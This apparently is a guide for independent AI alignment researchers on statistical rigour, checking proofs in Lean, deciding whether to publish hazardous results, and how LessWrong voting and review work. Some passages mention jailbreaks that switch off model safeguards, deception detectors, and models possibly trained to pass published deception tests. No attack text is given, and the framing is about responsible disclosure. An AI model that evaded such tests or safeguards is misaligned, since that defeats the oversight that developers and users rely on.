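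Suppose the researcher in the deception study tests 40 features and counts any result with a p-value below 0.05, the usual threshold, as a discovery. If none of the features is related to deception, each still has a 5% chance of passing, so on average two will pass (40 × 0.05 = 2). If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^40, or 87%. A researcher who reports only the strongest result and omits the other 39 will therefore probably have a publishable but false finding.

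The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. Each feature then needs a p-value below 0.05/40 = 0.00125, and the chance of any false discovery falls to 4.9%. Alternatively, researchers can pick features on one set of data and test them again on another. A useless feature then has a probability of 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 of passing both tests by chance, and across 40 features the chance of any false discovery is 9.5%. Dividing the second threshold by the number of features that reach the second test brings this below 5%.

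Both remedies make real effects easier to miss. The last column of this table assumes a real feature whose effect is three times the standard error when the researcher uses all the original data.

| Rule | Expected false discoveries if no feature is real | Chance of at least one | Chance of finding the real feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test each feature at 0.05 | 2 | 87% | 85% |
| Test each feature at 0.00125 | 0.05 | 4.9% | 41% |
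| Choose on half the data, confirm on the other half | 0.1 | 9.5% | 32% |
| Choose on all the data, confirm on an equally large new set | 0.1 | 9.5% | 72% |

Splitting a small dataset therefore has a serious drawback, and a researcher who can collect new data should usually do that instead. Held-out data also works when the researcher has lost count of the tests. Someone who tried 40 features at three layers of the model, with two ways of averaging, has run 240 tests, so the threshold of 0.00125 is far too lenient. But the held-out set must stay untouched until the end, and it won't help if the lies in both datasets are longer than the honest answers, because a feature that tracks length will pass both times.

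MATS's study of its own fellows had the same problem. It contains 31 analyses and makes no overall correction for their number. Instead, its analyst relies on whether findings recur in different cohorts, and has the most confidence in those that do, such as the finding that a coding test predicted who got in but not how mentors later rated them. The analyst also warns readers not to make much of results from a single cohort.

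After these tests, the researcher should release the code, data and random seeds so that a reader can rerun the experiment without guessing how it worked. It is then worth asking a critical reader, ideally someone who expects the claim to be false, to try to refute it. A friend who reads for clarity may miss other explanations for the result, such as a lie detector responding to length because the lies in the dataset were longer than the true statements.

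Finally, the researcher should report what failed, including the features that didn't pass and the models on which the effect disappeared. The Dovetail organiser did something similar by stating publicly that three years of research had not yet produced a result. Publishing this is awkward for someone about to apply for more grants, and if funders punish such admissions, researchers will make fewer of them.

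### Checking a theory

A theorist can start by trying a definition on the smallest cases it covers, then look for a counterexample. The theorem that Wentworth and Lorell thought they had proved shows how this works. It concerns natural latents, variables that summarise what two observations have in common. For example, the temperature of a metal bar explains why readings at its two ends agree, and someone could estimate it from either end. Wentworth and Lorell study such variables partly to learn when different minds, including AI systems, would arrive at the same concepts.

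For observations X and Y, a summary V has three errors:

- I(X;Y|V) is the information X and Y still share once V is known.
- I(V;X|Y) is what X reveals about V beyond what Y already does.
- I(V;Y|X) is the same with X and Y swapped.

V may contain randomness, while a deterministic summary D is an exact function of X and Y. The errors of D are I(X;Y|D), H(D|X) and H(D|Y), where H(D|X) is the uncertainty about D that remains once X is known. According to the theorem, some D always has a total error at most C times that of any V, where C is a fixed number.

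Lorell (2026), in *Redux Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic*, finally proved it after about a month of work with language models. A commenter wanted a stronger version, in which D would have to explain the link between X and Y at least as well as V does. Another commenter posted a counterexample from the AI model Claude Opus 5. In it, X is a fair coin toss, and Y is a copy of X that is wrong 10% of the time. V reveals X in a random 1% of cases and is otherwise blank. V then explains 1% of the information that X and Y share, and its other two errors total about 0.0047 bits. A constant D explains nothing, so it does worse than V. Every other D has errors of at least 0.47 bits, 100 times as much as V. If V reveals X in only 0.1% of cases, the ratio becomes 1,000, so no fixed C can work. The first commenter agreed that the stronger version was false.

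Testing examples can also give false reassurance. Lorell's numerical tests repeatedly suggested that the smallest possible C for the original theorem was about 1.838. A contributor later used a construction on 30 points to show that C must be greater than 2.

Lorell wrote the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a small program called the kernel checks every step of an argument. The first version gave C = 1771, and Lorell thought the proof too ugly to write out in prose. Contributors then reduced C to below 7, again with Lean proofs. The smaller constant makes the result more useful. If V has a total error of 0.01 bits, C = 1771 guarantees only that some D has an error below 17.7 bits, which is no help when X and Y share less information than that. With C = 7, the limit is 0.07 bits.

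Lean has become much more affordable for people working alone. The Dovetail organiser tried to hire contractors to write two existing proofs in Lean and concluded in early 2025 that it would cost far too much. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* puts the price of a useful AI coding assistant at about $20 a month, or perhaps $100 for a leading model, although the writer still had to guide it through the whole job. One of Lorell's commenters spent about three weeks trying to get a similar proof from a model before giving up.

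Lean cannot check that the formal statement is the one the researcher meant. Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, argues that a valid proof of the wrong statement is worse than no proof, but that people can check a short statement far more easily than a long argument. Checking the statement still takes care. Another contributor extended the theorem to any number of observations, read the formal definitions and was satisfied with them. He then noticed that the proof covered summaries that can be recovered from all the observations but one. He had meant the stronger kind, which can be recovered from any single observation, and had to extend the proof.

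Lorell's original theorem was better protected against mistranslation. Someone else had already written the same conjecture in Lean, independently and without AI, and then connected Lorell's proof to that version. A mistranslation would have gone unnoticed only if both people had made equivalent mistakes. A lone researcher can get a similar check by asking a colleague to formalise the claim from a plain-English description, without seeing the existing Lean code.

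The theorem holds for anything that fits the definition of a natural latent, but Lean can't show that the concepts inside a trained AI system fit that definition, or that knowing that they do would make the system safer. One contributor who had put a lot of computing time into the problem doubted that it was particularly important to the wider research programme. *The Plan − 2025 Update* proposes testing the definitions by applying the mathematics to many ordinary physical systems and seeing whether it fits. If it failed to pick out temperature in a metal bar, there would be good reason to doubt the definition, even if Lean had accepted many proofs about it.

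## Deciding whether a result is safe to publish

A correct result can still do harm once other people know it. An independent researcher can publish such a result without asking anyone, and nobody can take it back.

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines an information hazard, or infohazard, as a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, such as that a fission bomb is possible, from which a capable reader can work out the details. An attention hazard comes from pointing out which information is most dangerous, even if that information is already public.

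Alignment research can produce each of these hazards. *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022), by the alignment research company Conjecture, lists examples that worried the company. They all concern capability externalities, the help that safety research unintentionally gives to people making AI systems more powerful. Code that trains neural networks faster would be a data hazard in Bostrom's terms, and a theory that leads to faster training would be an idea hazard. Conjecture also didn't want outsiders to know that it was using, or was even interested in, a published technique for faster training. Competitors could already read about the technique, but they might not have realised it was worth trying.

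Researchers also look for ways past a model's safeguards so that its developer can fix the weaknesses. If they publish a method before the developer has done so, anyone who reads it can use it. Publishing safety tests carries a less obvious risk. Marius and Lawrence warn in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* that companies might train their models to pass published tests for deception, leaving other kinds of deception undetected. They suggest keeping some tests unpublished.

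Bostrom thinks the best response to an information hazard is often to carry on as if it did not exist, because information brings such large benefits. Trying to suppress a secret can also draw attention to it. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

### When several people have the same result

One researcher's caution achieves little if others have the same result and any of them can publish it. Suppose ten researchers independently reach a harmful result, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all ten withhold it is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 65%. This is the same unilateralist's curse that affects grantmakers who can act alone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg,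 2016) shows that it arises even when everyone wants only to do good. The paper proposes a principle of conformity, which would discourage people from acting alone.

Researchers can follow the principle by asking other people before they publish. Suppose each researcher consults two advisers, whose errors are independent and as frequent as the researcher's own. If all three must agree that a result is safe, each researcher publishes a harmful one 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1), and the chance that any of the ten does so falls to about 1%.

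Advisers can also mistake a safe result for a harmful one. The table shows the chance that a result is published if each person has a 10% chance of judging a harmful result safe and a 20% chance of judging a safe result harmful.

| Who decides | Harmful result, ten holders | Harmful result, one holder | Safe result, one holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| The researcher alone | 65% | 10% | 80% |
| A majority of the researcher and two advisers | 25% | 2.8% | 90% |
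| All three must agree | 1.0% | 0.1% | 51% |

When only one researcher has the result, putting the decision to a majority vote leads to fewer harmful results being published and fewer safe ones being suppressed than if the researcher decides alone. Requiring unanimity is much harder to justify, because it suppresses almost half of the safe results. If one result in 100 is harmful, publishing a harmful result would have to be about 1,400 times as bad as publishing a safe one is good for unanimity to be the better rule. Someone who thinks a capability advance could bring human extinction closer might accept that ratio for a few results, but is unlikely to for most.

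Requiring advisers to be unanimous makes more sense when many researchers have the same result. If ten researchers have a result that is safe to publish and each consults separate advisers, at least one gets approval 99.9% of the time, so the rule rarely keeps a safe result from being published. It therefore suits an obvious attack on a popular model better than an obscure theory that nobody else is working on.

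These figures depend heavily on people making independent mistakes. If all ten researchers believed the same bad argument from the same forum, they would all publish or all keep quiet, and the risk would be 10% instead of 65%. But advisers who shared that belief would not catch the mistake, so a researcher gains more from one adviser with a different background than from several who think alike.

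The curse also assumes that researchers don't ask themselves why nobody else has published. The LessWrong post *Rational unilateralists aren’t so cursed* considers what happens if they do. A researcher who thinks a paper would be beneficial might take others' silence as a sign that they disagree, and keep quiet too. But if everyone reasons this way, the silence isn't evidence of anyone's opinion, and each researcher has only their own to rely on. The stable solution is for researchers with a favourable opinion to publish only some of the time. If there are 15 researchers who are each right 75% of the time, and both kinds of error are equally bad, those with a favourable opinion publish about 15% of the time.

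Under these assumptions, the chance that somebody publishes a harmful paper falls from 99% to 43%, but a beneficial paper stays unpublished 18% of the time. If the 15 talked to each other and took a majority vote, they would make the wrong decision only 1.7% of the time. Real researchers won't randomize their decisions to publish, but the comparison is a good argument for asking others what they think instead of guessing.

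Real advisers may not do as well as these imaginary ones. An adviser who approves a harmful paper may be partly blamed for it, but one who blocks a good paper usually isn't blamed, because few people know the paper existed. This would push advisers towards refusing. The essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* also points out that Bostrom and his co-authors concede that history does not support their principle.

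### How two organisations restricted their research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the theory of alignment, decided in 2018 to keep most of its new results internal. It would release a result only after an explicit decision, usually because it expected a specific safety benefit. One of several reasons Nate Soares (2018) gave in *2018 update our new research directions* was that it is hard to predict where basic ideas will lead. Some resemble interval arithmetic, which makes calculations safer but not faster by calculating upper and lower bounds so that errors can't grow unnoticed. Others resemble probability theory, which can't recognise a cat in a photograph but was central to discovering machine learning methods that can.

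Soares also thought that the prospect of publishing made researchers avoid ideas whose dangers they had not yet considered. MIRI tried closed retreats and rooms where everyone understood that the ideas would stay private, and researchers reported that they could think more freely. Those reports are weak evidence that the research improved. Still, the policy sensibly let researchers discuss an idea with colleagues first and assess its dangers only when someone wanted to release it.

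Soares said he expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would get less feedback from researchers elsewhere and find it harder to recruit, and donors would struggle to tell whether its work deserved support. MIRI's researchers could still show their work to each other, but an independent researcher who adopted the same policy might have no readers.

The policy Conjecture published in 2022 had three levels of secrecy. Only people on a written list could know about a secret project. A private project was open to named groups, such as everyone at Conjecture or at another alignment organisation, and a public one was open to everybody. A senior leader served as infohazard coordinator and had access to everything.

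Conjecture justified the lists with arithmetic similar to that of the unilateralist's curse. If each of 30 people has a 99% chance of keeping every secret, the chance that all 30 do so is 74%. It falls to 21% if each person is 95% reliable, and to 4% at 90%.

Under this policy, anyone could ask to start a project in secret, and the coordinator needed a good reason to refuse. Making a private project public required the agreement of every member and a strong majority of trusted outsiders. Conjecture was considering four people as the outsiders, including Wentworth. Consulting outsiders is a good protection against a company's wish to publicise its work, but projects that start in secret will tend to stay secret because making them public is harder.

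Conjecture also told staff to share secret and private information by word of mouth where possible. This reduces leaks, but it leaves fewer records for anyone checking the work later. The policy mostly set out who would judge whether an idea was dangerous. Apart from the five examples, it gave little guidance on how to judge.

### The dispute over interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability, or reverse-engineering neural networks, is popular with independent researchers and might show whether a model is deceiving people. But understanding how a network works could also help someone build a more powerful one.

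Marius and Lawrence describe three ways interpretability research might help make models more capable. A study could directly reveal a way to improve a model, give other researchers an idea for one, or supply tools that let them test their own ideas faster. When they wrote, Marius and Lawrence knew of no attempt to make a network more interpretable that had also made it more capable, but they knew of two capability papers whose authors confirmed that work on induction heads was a core motivation. Induction heads are parts of a language model that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what came next.

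H3, a paper that proposed a new design for language models, caused particular concern. In a comment on *Interpretability externalities case study*, Lawrence recalled that worries about H3 on Twitter had helped to prompt the post he wrote with Marius. In another version of that discussion, *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, he said that other capability papers had also credited interpretability, but that as far as he knew none of these advances had been used in the best models.

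*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* credits the long study of attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier parts of a text, with many fundamental improvements. Much of that study was looser and more intuitive than what people usually call mechanistic interpretability, so whether interpretability has already aided capabilities depends partly on how broadly one defines it.

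A clean record would also prove less than it seems to, because a few findings probably account for most of the harm and most of the benefit. If one paper in 200 gave capabilities a large boost, there would still be a 78% chance (0.995^50) that a run of 50 papers included none that did. Marius and Lawrence expect better tools to help safety and capabilities in rough proportion, so interpretability may have done little harm so far because it hasn't yet been much use for anything.

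Researchers who accept most of these facts still disagree about what to do. James Payor, one of the three people named in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round, commented on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* that a well-known series of studies of transformers, the networks behind most language models, was great work but probably harmful to publish. He thinks that far more people work on capabilities than on understanding models, and that improving a model is easier than understanding it. He would rather recruit researchers through invitation-only workshops. Soares would like a large community that shares its findings freely, but only among its members.

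Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, strongly favours openness. He thinks the field needs many more people, including academics who are excited about capabilities, and that worrying about every indirect effect would paralyse it. He still thinks it is worth asking whether a result would directly help someone improve a model without teaching them anything about how it works. Nanda and another researcher, Stephen Casper, argue that if a project would be too dangerous to publish, it is often better to work on something else. This advice especially suits people working alone, who would otherwise spend a grant on results they could not share.

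The case for publishing most of this work seems stronger than the case against. The known harms are few and indirect, and almost every paper benefits from readers who can find its mistakes and build on it. But the risk varies a lot between projects. Marius and Lawrence see very little danger in a paper that finds another example of a known mechanism, and more danger in a basic insight that could change how people design or train networks.

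Payor's alternative would also be difficult for independent researchers. When someone asked how sharing within a trusted group would work, he said he mostly meant keeping results inside a single research group, and admitted he had no better answer for independents. He wondered about a version of arXiv where authors choose their readers, perhaps with a legal promise not to use the work for capabilities, but he couldn't picture it working.

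### What a researcher without an institution can do

Most independent researchers will rarely face this decision. Marius and Lawrence tell newcomers not to worry much about a first project without a mentor, and Nanda adds that such a project probably won't produce good research, let alone an accidental capability advance. For researchers who do face the decision, Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) give advice in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* that doesn't depend on having an employer. They recommend thinking about hazards before starting the work, considering how much the information would help both good and bad actors, and releasing it in the way that most disadvantages bad actors.

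Suppose a researcher testing a lie detector notices that a short passage of text switches off the safeguards on models from two companies. The researcher should first repeat the test, since the result may be false and false results are rarely dangerous. The researcher should confirm only what is needed to decide whether publication is safe, because making the attack more reliable or trying it on ten more models would also make it more useful to a criminal.

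The researcher can then describe the result without including the text. "A short passage disables the safeguards on two widely used models, and using it takes no expertise" is enough for an adviser to see why the matter is serious and decide whether they need to know more. The researcher should send this description to two informed people who are free to say no. At least one should not be a friend, a co-author or anyone who would gain from the publication. Agreeing beforehand whether one refusal is enough to stop release also helps, because a researcher who has just been told no will be tempted to keep asking until someone says yes.

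The biosecurity essay *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* argues that scientific incentives discourage researchers from getting early advice. Researchers who share an unpublished idea may worry that someone else will publish it first, and those who need visible results to win their next grant have more to lose than those on a salary.

Next, the researcher should find out what is already public, preferably by searching quietly. Asking on a forum whether anyone has tried this kind of attack could create the attention hazard that Bostrom describes. Republishing a method that a paper already explains adds much less risk, but it may still add some. The biosecurity essay gives no references for one of its paragraphs because every link to a public hazard makes the dangerous details easier to find.

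The researcher should tell the two companies about the attack before publishing it, with enough detail to reproduce it and a proposed publication date. Without a deadline, a company can leave the problem unfixed and keep the researcher silent. Telling companies first works well for a flaw in a particular product, but badly for a faster training method if the aim is to avoid speeding up capabilities, because AI companies are the ones most able to use it.

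The researcher can then choose how much to release:

- Full release suits a flaw that the companies have fixed, or a method that is already well known. Anyone can check the result.
- Partial release might give the success rates and the general cause but leave out the text. Readers can criticise the experiment's design but can't repeat it.
- Delayed release keeps the details back until a fix is ready or a fixed date arrives. Outsiders can check everything, but only later.
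- Private release sends the work to a few chosen readers, and its quality then depends on how carefully they read it.

A result posted only on a specialist forum can still spread widely. Marius and Lawrence think that, of all public venues, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum probably have the highest share of readers who care about alignment. But they note that Nanda's work on how networks suddenly learn to generalise reached many academics after a Twitter thread about it went viral. Sharing a result privately is safer, but the small groups that exchange unpublished documents usually leave out newcomers.

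Finally, the researcher should write down the decision, a date for reconsidering it and the advisers' opinions. To make the record more convincing, the researcher can post a file's cryptographic hash, a short code computed from its contents, while keeping the file private. If the file later becomes public, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the file hasn't changed. The file should include some random text so that outsiders can't test guesses about its contents against the hash. The hash proves that the researcher had written the claim by the date of posting, but not that the claim is true.

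### A discovery that outsiders could not check

AI companies recently made a similar decision with far more at stake. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They told the US government promptly and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. Their public statement omits the names of the algorithms, the methods and the exact dates of discovery. They said that newer US standards, meant to withstand quantum computers, are unaffected, and urged everyone to move to them.

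Two days earlier, outside experts could only guess at the reason for government warnings. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to breaking news from tech companies*, the cryptographer Eamonn Postlethwaite gave three possible explanations: an attack that runs on ordinary computers, a more efficient attack for quantum computers, or a better way to correct quantum computers' errors. He found no public information that made any of them more likely. The companies say the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, which makes the error-correction explanation unlikely, but their statement gives cryptographers nothing they can test.

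Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, quotes the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who called the discovery both new and valid. The agency had learned of it from its US partner through classified channels. Because the agency doesn't sell AI models, its assessment is more credible than the companies' own, but the public can't check that assessment either.

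Publishing a result can let experts judge the danger for themselves, as it did earlier that week. For two weeks, people had speculated that an AI model had secretly broken widely used encryption, and some falsely claimed on social media that it had defeated RSA, a common method. Anthropic then released four papers on newer encryption standards. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that one paper described a theoretical quantum attack that would need vastly more operations than there are atoms in the universe. The other three supported the security of this kind of encryption. Cryptographers could see from the papers that there was no immediate danger.

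Withholding the methods still seems reasonable for the weaknesses. Replacing cryptography takes years in many organisations, and Anthropic and OpenAI themselves don't expect to finish before the first half of 2027. An independent researcher could copy much of their approach by telling the people who can fix the problem, stating clearly what is not affected and finding someone credible to confirm the result. Getting a national security agency to confirm it would be much harder.

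### When a claim of danger hides an empty result

Secrecy removes the public criticism that catches some errors in open work. Wentworth and Lorell believed their faulty proof until two other researchers read it. If they had considered the theorem too dangerous to share, they might have built on it for years. A false result kept secret can also spread within a trusted group, where each member assumes that another has checked it.

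Secrets also give their holders status. Bostrom quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that people rise in secretive organisations by gaining access to deeper secrets, and that such people naturally regard publication as dangerous. Bostrom adds that restrictions on information have often served special interests. In a small field, a researcher with a reputation for important unpublished ideas may win respect that the ideas wouldn't earn if people could read them.

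A funder or a reader therefore can't assume that a claim of danger is true. Suppose that, of 100 researchers, one has a result that is too dangerous to publish and says so. Another 20 have little to show for their time, and two of them falsely make the same claim. Only one in three of these claims would be true. If dangerous results are as rare among beginners as Marius and Lawrence believe, an even smaller share of beginners' claims would be true.

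Refusing to believe any such claim would also be a mistake, because it would push researchers with dangerous results to publish them as proof. A better response is to ask that one informed reader review the work in confidence. If that reader confirms 90% of the real results and 10% of the empty ones, 82% of the confirmed claims will be true. The reader should report separately on whether the result is correct and whether it is dangerous, because someone who knows enough to judge its correctness may have no special insight into its danger. The same is true of anyone who later has to evaluate a grant with unpublished output.

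## What forum votes, comments and moderation catch

Independent researchers who publish usually post their results on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, where readers can vote on them, comment on them or ignore them. For many posts, this is the only outside check the work gets.

### Votes and karma

LessWrong asks users to upvote what they want to see more of and downvote what they want to see less of. A reader may therefore upvote a post they believe is wrong, perhaps because it is well written or raises a neglected question. Comments have a separate agreement score, so readers can upvote a comment for its argument and still mark that they disagree with its conclusion.

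Votes from users with more karma can count for more. According to LessWrong's *Vote strength*, a normal vote is worth 1 point, or 2 points from a user with at least 1,000 karma. Users can also cast strong votes, whose value rises faster with karma. The EA Forum's *Vote strength* gives the full scale for that forum, a sister site for the effective altruism movement that runs on the same software. A strong vote there is worth 1 point from a new user, 6 from a user with 1,000 karma and 10 from a user with 25,000. A score of 30 could therefore come from 30 new users or from strong upvotes by three users with 25,000 karma. It could also come from 50 points of upvotes and 20 points of downvotes.

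Supporters of weighted voting argue that it stops a rush of newcomers from taking over the site whenever a topic becomes popular, and that people with high karma have usually written things other users valued. Both points seem right. But users can earn karma by writing about any subject, so someone who earned it with essays on negotiation has as much say over a post on neural networks as someone who earned the same amount by posting research on them.

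### Who gets in

LessWrong moderators review submissions before publication only if they come from people who have never posted or commented, or from a few other users. The site's advice to newcomers is that a first post is a bit like a job application. A moderator can turn away an obviously confused post at this stage, but finding a subtle mistake in a proof could take hours.

The Alignment Forum mostly vets its members rather than their individual posts. Members' posts also appear on LessWrong, where non-members can comment. Some users think the bar for membership is too high and excludes good work. Defenders usually reply that most academic discussion happens in closed venues anyway, and that the forum has made more of the field's discussion public. Membership is decent evidence that someone thought well of a researcher's earlier work, but much weaker evidence that a new post is good.

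Moderators also curate some posts, which means featuring them for a wider audience. Curation doesn't certify that a post is correct either. One moderator curated an essay arguing that text from a language model isn't testimony because it has no human-like mind behind it, and later wrote that readers could accept the essay's conclusion without being confident in that premise.

### The annual Review

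Through its annual Review, LessWrong tries to judge posts after the initial excitement has faded. Users nominate posts from a given year and hold a preliminary vote to decide which ones most need attention. They then write reviews and vote again. The results for 2021 came out on 1 February 2023, 13 to 25 months after the posts were published.

RobertM (2023) reports in *The LessWrong 2022 Review* that users nominated 291 posts from 2021 and 339 from 2022. *AGI Ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, came first in the preliminary vote for 2022. *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, a reply by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, came fourth. The two posts contradict each other in places, so voters must have been rewarding something besides correctness, probably importance.

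Some written reviews make the same distinction. Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher, called a post about AI disasters that could happen without a single villain one of the most important ever written on the subject. He had told everyone he mentored to study it, even though some of its assumptions did not convince him.

Other reviewers check details. *Highlights and Prizes from the 2021 Review Phase* includes a review in which someone starting graduate work on the biology of ageing assessed John Wentworth's essay on the subject. The reviewer knew the relevant literature, asked for more citations, and used published results to question a claim about how quickly certain drugs wear off. Wentworth replied to the review.

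By late January 2023, LessWrong had awarded $4,425 to reviewers in that round, typically $50 to $100 for a review that took some effort. A reviewer of one alignment paper estimated that the work took about eight hours, half of it spent rereading the paper and earlier research. At the usual rates, that would be $6 to $13 an hour. The prizes are unlikely to persuade a busy expert to write a review, though they are a pleasant thank-you for people who wanted to write one anyway.

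| Part of the system | Who decides | What it mainly measures |
|---|---|---|
| Karma | Users, with weighted votes | Whether readers want more posts like this one |
| Agreement score on comments | Users | Whether readers share the commenter's view |
| Admission and moderation | Moderators | Whether a person or post meets a basic standard |
| Curation | Moderators | Whether a post deserves a wider audience |
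| Review vote | Users, a year or more later | Whether a post still seems important |
| Comments and written reviews | Anyone willing to write one | Importance, and sometimes correctness |

### Would more reviewing catch more errors?

In the winter of 2022–23, Oliver Habryka asked alignment researchers to try the Review as a substitute for a proper review process in their field. In his call for reviews, he named Rohin Shah and Buck Shlegeris among the people he had talked to about the lack of such a process. Supporters hope a proper process would make authors write more clearly, catch some of their errors and help readers find the most important results.

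Shah replied that he wasn't optimistic. He thought a lot of alignment work was conceptually confused or stated its points without arguing for them, but that reviewers could fix this only if they reasoned better than the authors. He expected reviewers to repeat old disagreements about whether the work was worth doing instead of discussing the details, which he would find more useful. Shlegeris agreed with him about a review run on the Alignment Forum.

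Raemon, who helps run LessWrong, thought this attitude was self-defeating. Shah and Shlegeris presumably believed they reasoned better than the writers who frustrated them, so their own reviews would meet the standard. Raemon wasn't sure such reviews were worth their time, but thought reviewing could build up from year to year.

Another commenter pointed out that reviewers don't need to make fewer mistakes than authors, only different ones. If an author left ten errors in a paper, a weaker researcher who would notice 30% of them would find three on average. But if both learned the subject from the same forum posts and have the same blind spots, the reviewer might find none. Shah admitted he had overstated his case, but he still didn't expect reviewers to catch the problems.

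Shah's doubts came from reading existing forum comments. He found that commenters engaged poorly with detail, and he thought the typical commenter didn't know enough machine learning to judge a technical paper. He thought academic reviewers usually put most of their effort into the details and only briefly consider whether the work is new and significant.

Habryka's review of a series of debates about how difficult alignment is fits Shah's prediction well. He wrote that many people's jobs and funding depend on the pessimists being wrong, and that he regretted supporting a community that couldn't really take the pessimists' arguments seriously. If he is right, this is a serious problem for the field, but his review doesn't show whether any particular step in those arguments fails.

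Shah also explained why the most useful criticism may never appear on a forum. He often sends comments on papers privately to the authors. He guessed that publishing them would take perhaps ten times the work, because he would have to write for people with very different backgrounds and hold himself to a higher standard. A lack of technical comments is therefore not enough to tell whether anyone has read a post carefully.

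### The 2021 experiment

In February 2021, Adam Shimi asked for Alignment Forum posts that he, Joe Collman and Jérémy Perret could review in depth, as an attempt to bring something like peer review to the forum (*Suggestions of posts on the AF to review*, 2021). They wanted to learn which kinds of review help, and whether any alignment researcher can usefully review any other's work. Their project was unofficial, but they hoped to write guidelines for an official process later.

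Wentworth offered five of his posts. He thought the forum should normally tolerate half-finished ideas, but authors should be able to invite an all-out attack when they feel ready, and posts that survive should gain standing. Daniel Kokotajlo, another researcher, suggested starting with the posts that had the most karma. People presumably liked those most, so flaws in them would matter more.

The team first reviewed Kokotajlo's own *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*. An OOM is an order of magnitude, or a factor of ten, so +12 OOMs means a trillion times more computing power. Kokotajlo describes five AI systems that developers might build with that much, and argues that at least one would probably transform the world. He concludes that forecasters should put most of their probability on transformative AI needing no more than that much computing power.

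In *Review of “Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute”*, Shimi and his colleagues found the five systems worrying and accepted much of the argument. They complained that readers had to look in the references for crucial information. They objected mainly that Kokotajlo never defended the assumption that computing power could grow a trillionfold any time soon. They admitted that they hadn't fully studied the forecasting report he relied on.

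Kokotajlo replied that he neither assumed nor believed this. For example, suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that 6 orders of magnitude more computing power would be enough for transformative AI, and a 50% chance that 12 would be. If the five examples persuade the forecaster to raise the second figure to 80%, and the first is scaled up in proportion, it rises to 32%. Transformative AI then looks more likely to arrive soon, even if nobody ever has 12 orders of magnitude more computing power.

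One of the reviewers conceded that they had misread part of the post, but still thought that examples designed for 12 orders of magnitude gave no reason to expect success with 6. Another critic pointed out that new evidence about enormous projects might not change the 20%, in which case the whole 30-point increase would fall between 7 and 12 orders of magnitude. This disagreement was much better than the one in the review, and readers could see it because it took place in public.

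Three careful readers, working together, misidentified the central assumption of a popular post. They did better on the details, such as whether one of the imagined systems would need humans to design its goals by hand. Nearly two years later, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist reviewed the same post and found a weakness that the first three had mostly accepted. The post's examples described how much computing power each project would use, but not what it would achieve. The reviews are good evidence that different readers catch different problems, and that a single review can miss important ones.

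Perret wrote the second review in June 2021. It covered Abram Demski's research plan for teaching AI systems to follow norms when no single piece of human feedback is fully reliable. Perret objected that language, Demski's main example, has no one correct standard, and that the post never properly defined "feedback". He also thought the technical final section belonged in a separate post. An author could use most of these comments to improve the writing, which is one benefit that supporters of review hope for.

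That was apparently the last review in the series, and Habryka was still asking for a proper process about a year and a half later. A likely reason is that these reviews take a lot of work and bring little reward. In early 2023, LessWrong considered a retroactive prize of $400 to $1,000 for the first review, to be shared by three people.

Public reviewing can also discourage authors from posting. Academic reviewers normally send their criticism privately, but an author's friends and future funders may read criticism on a forum. One critic of public reviewing wanted reviewers to ask permission first, so that people would still feel free to post rough ideas. An invitation to attack the work, like Wentworth's, would solve this problem, but researchers whose work is weakest are probably the least likely to issue one.

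### How ideas gain standing

People who disagree about a post may still share assumptions that none of them questions. Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska, Amy Winecoff, Archana Ahlawat and Mona Wang of Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, studied the "epistemic culture" of AI safety, meaning the shared values and methods by which its members produce knowledge. They argue that people interested in effective altruism, the long-term future and human extinction have merged into one community.

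Ahmed and her colleagues analyse four ways this community develops and spreads its ideas: online community-building (including forums and career advice), forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. They say that building the community and producing knowledge reinforce each other. A student might read the forums, choose a career because of them, and later do research that other members discuss there. As members take jobs in companies, universities and policy organisations, their ideas come to influence people who have never visited the forums.

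Karma works similarly. Users gain voting power by writing things that earlier users liked, and then help decide what later users see. This could preserve good judgement, shared mistakes or both. Ahmed and her colleagues describe how the community sustains its ideas, which doesn't tell us whether any particular idea is wrong. Shah's comments suggest that the community is less united than their account implies. He thought it was hard to find alignment work whose value most researchers would agree on, except within a single school of thought.

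The study got very little scrutiny on LessWrong. A user shared its abstract and introduction, and the post drew three comments, none of which discussed whether the study was right. One reader found the introduction hard to get through and couldn't identify the main point, the user who had shared it explained that it wasn't their paper, and the third comment was about formatting.

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that researchers worried about extinction escaped some of academia's problems when they built their own institutions, but may also have lost some of its strengths. Established venues miss things too, so a researcher who distrusts forum opinion can't solve the problem just by submitting to a conference. The study appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday*, introduced by Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf. *Resisting AI and the Consolidation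 of Power* (Hendrix, 2024) quotes their view that a small group of industrialists limits what authors can say in mainstream computer science publications.

### Machine-written posts

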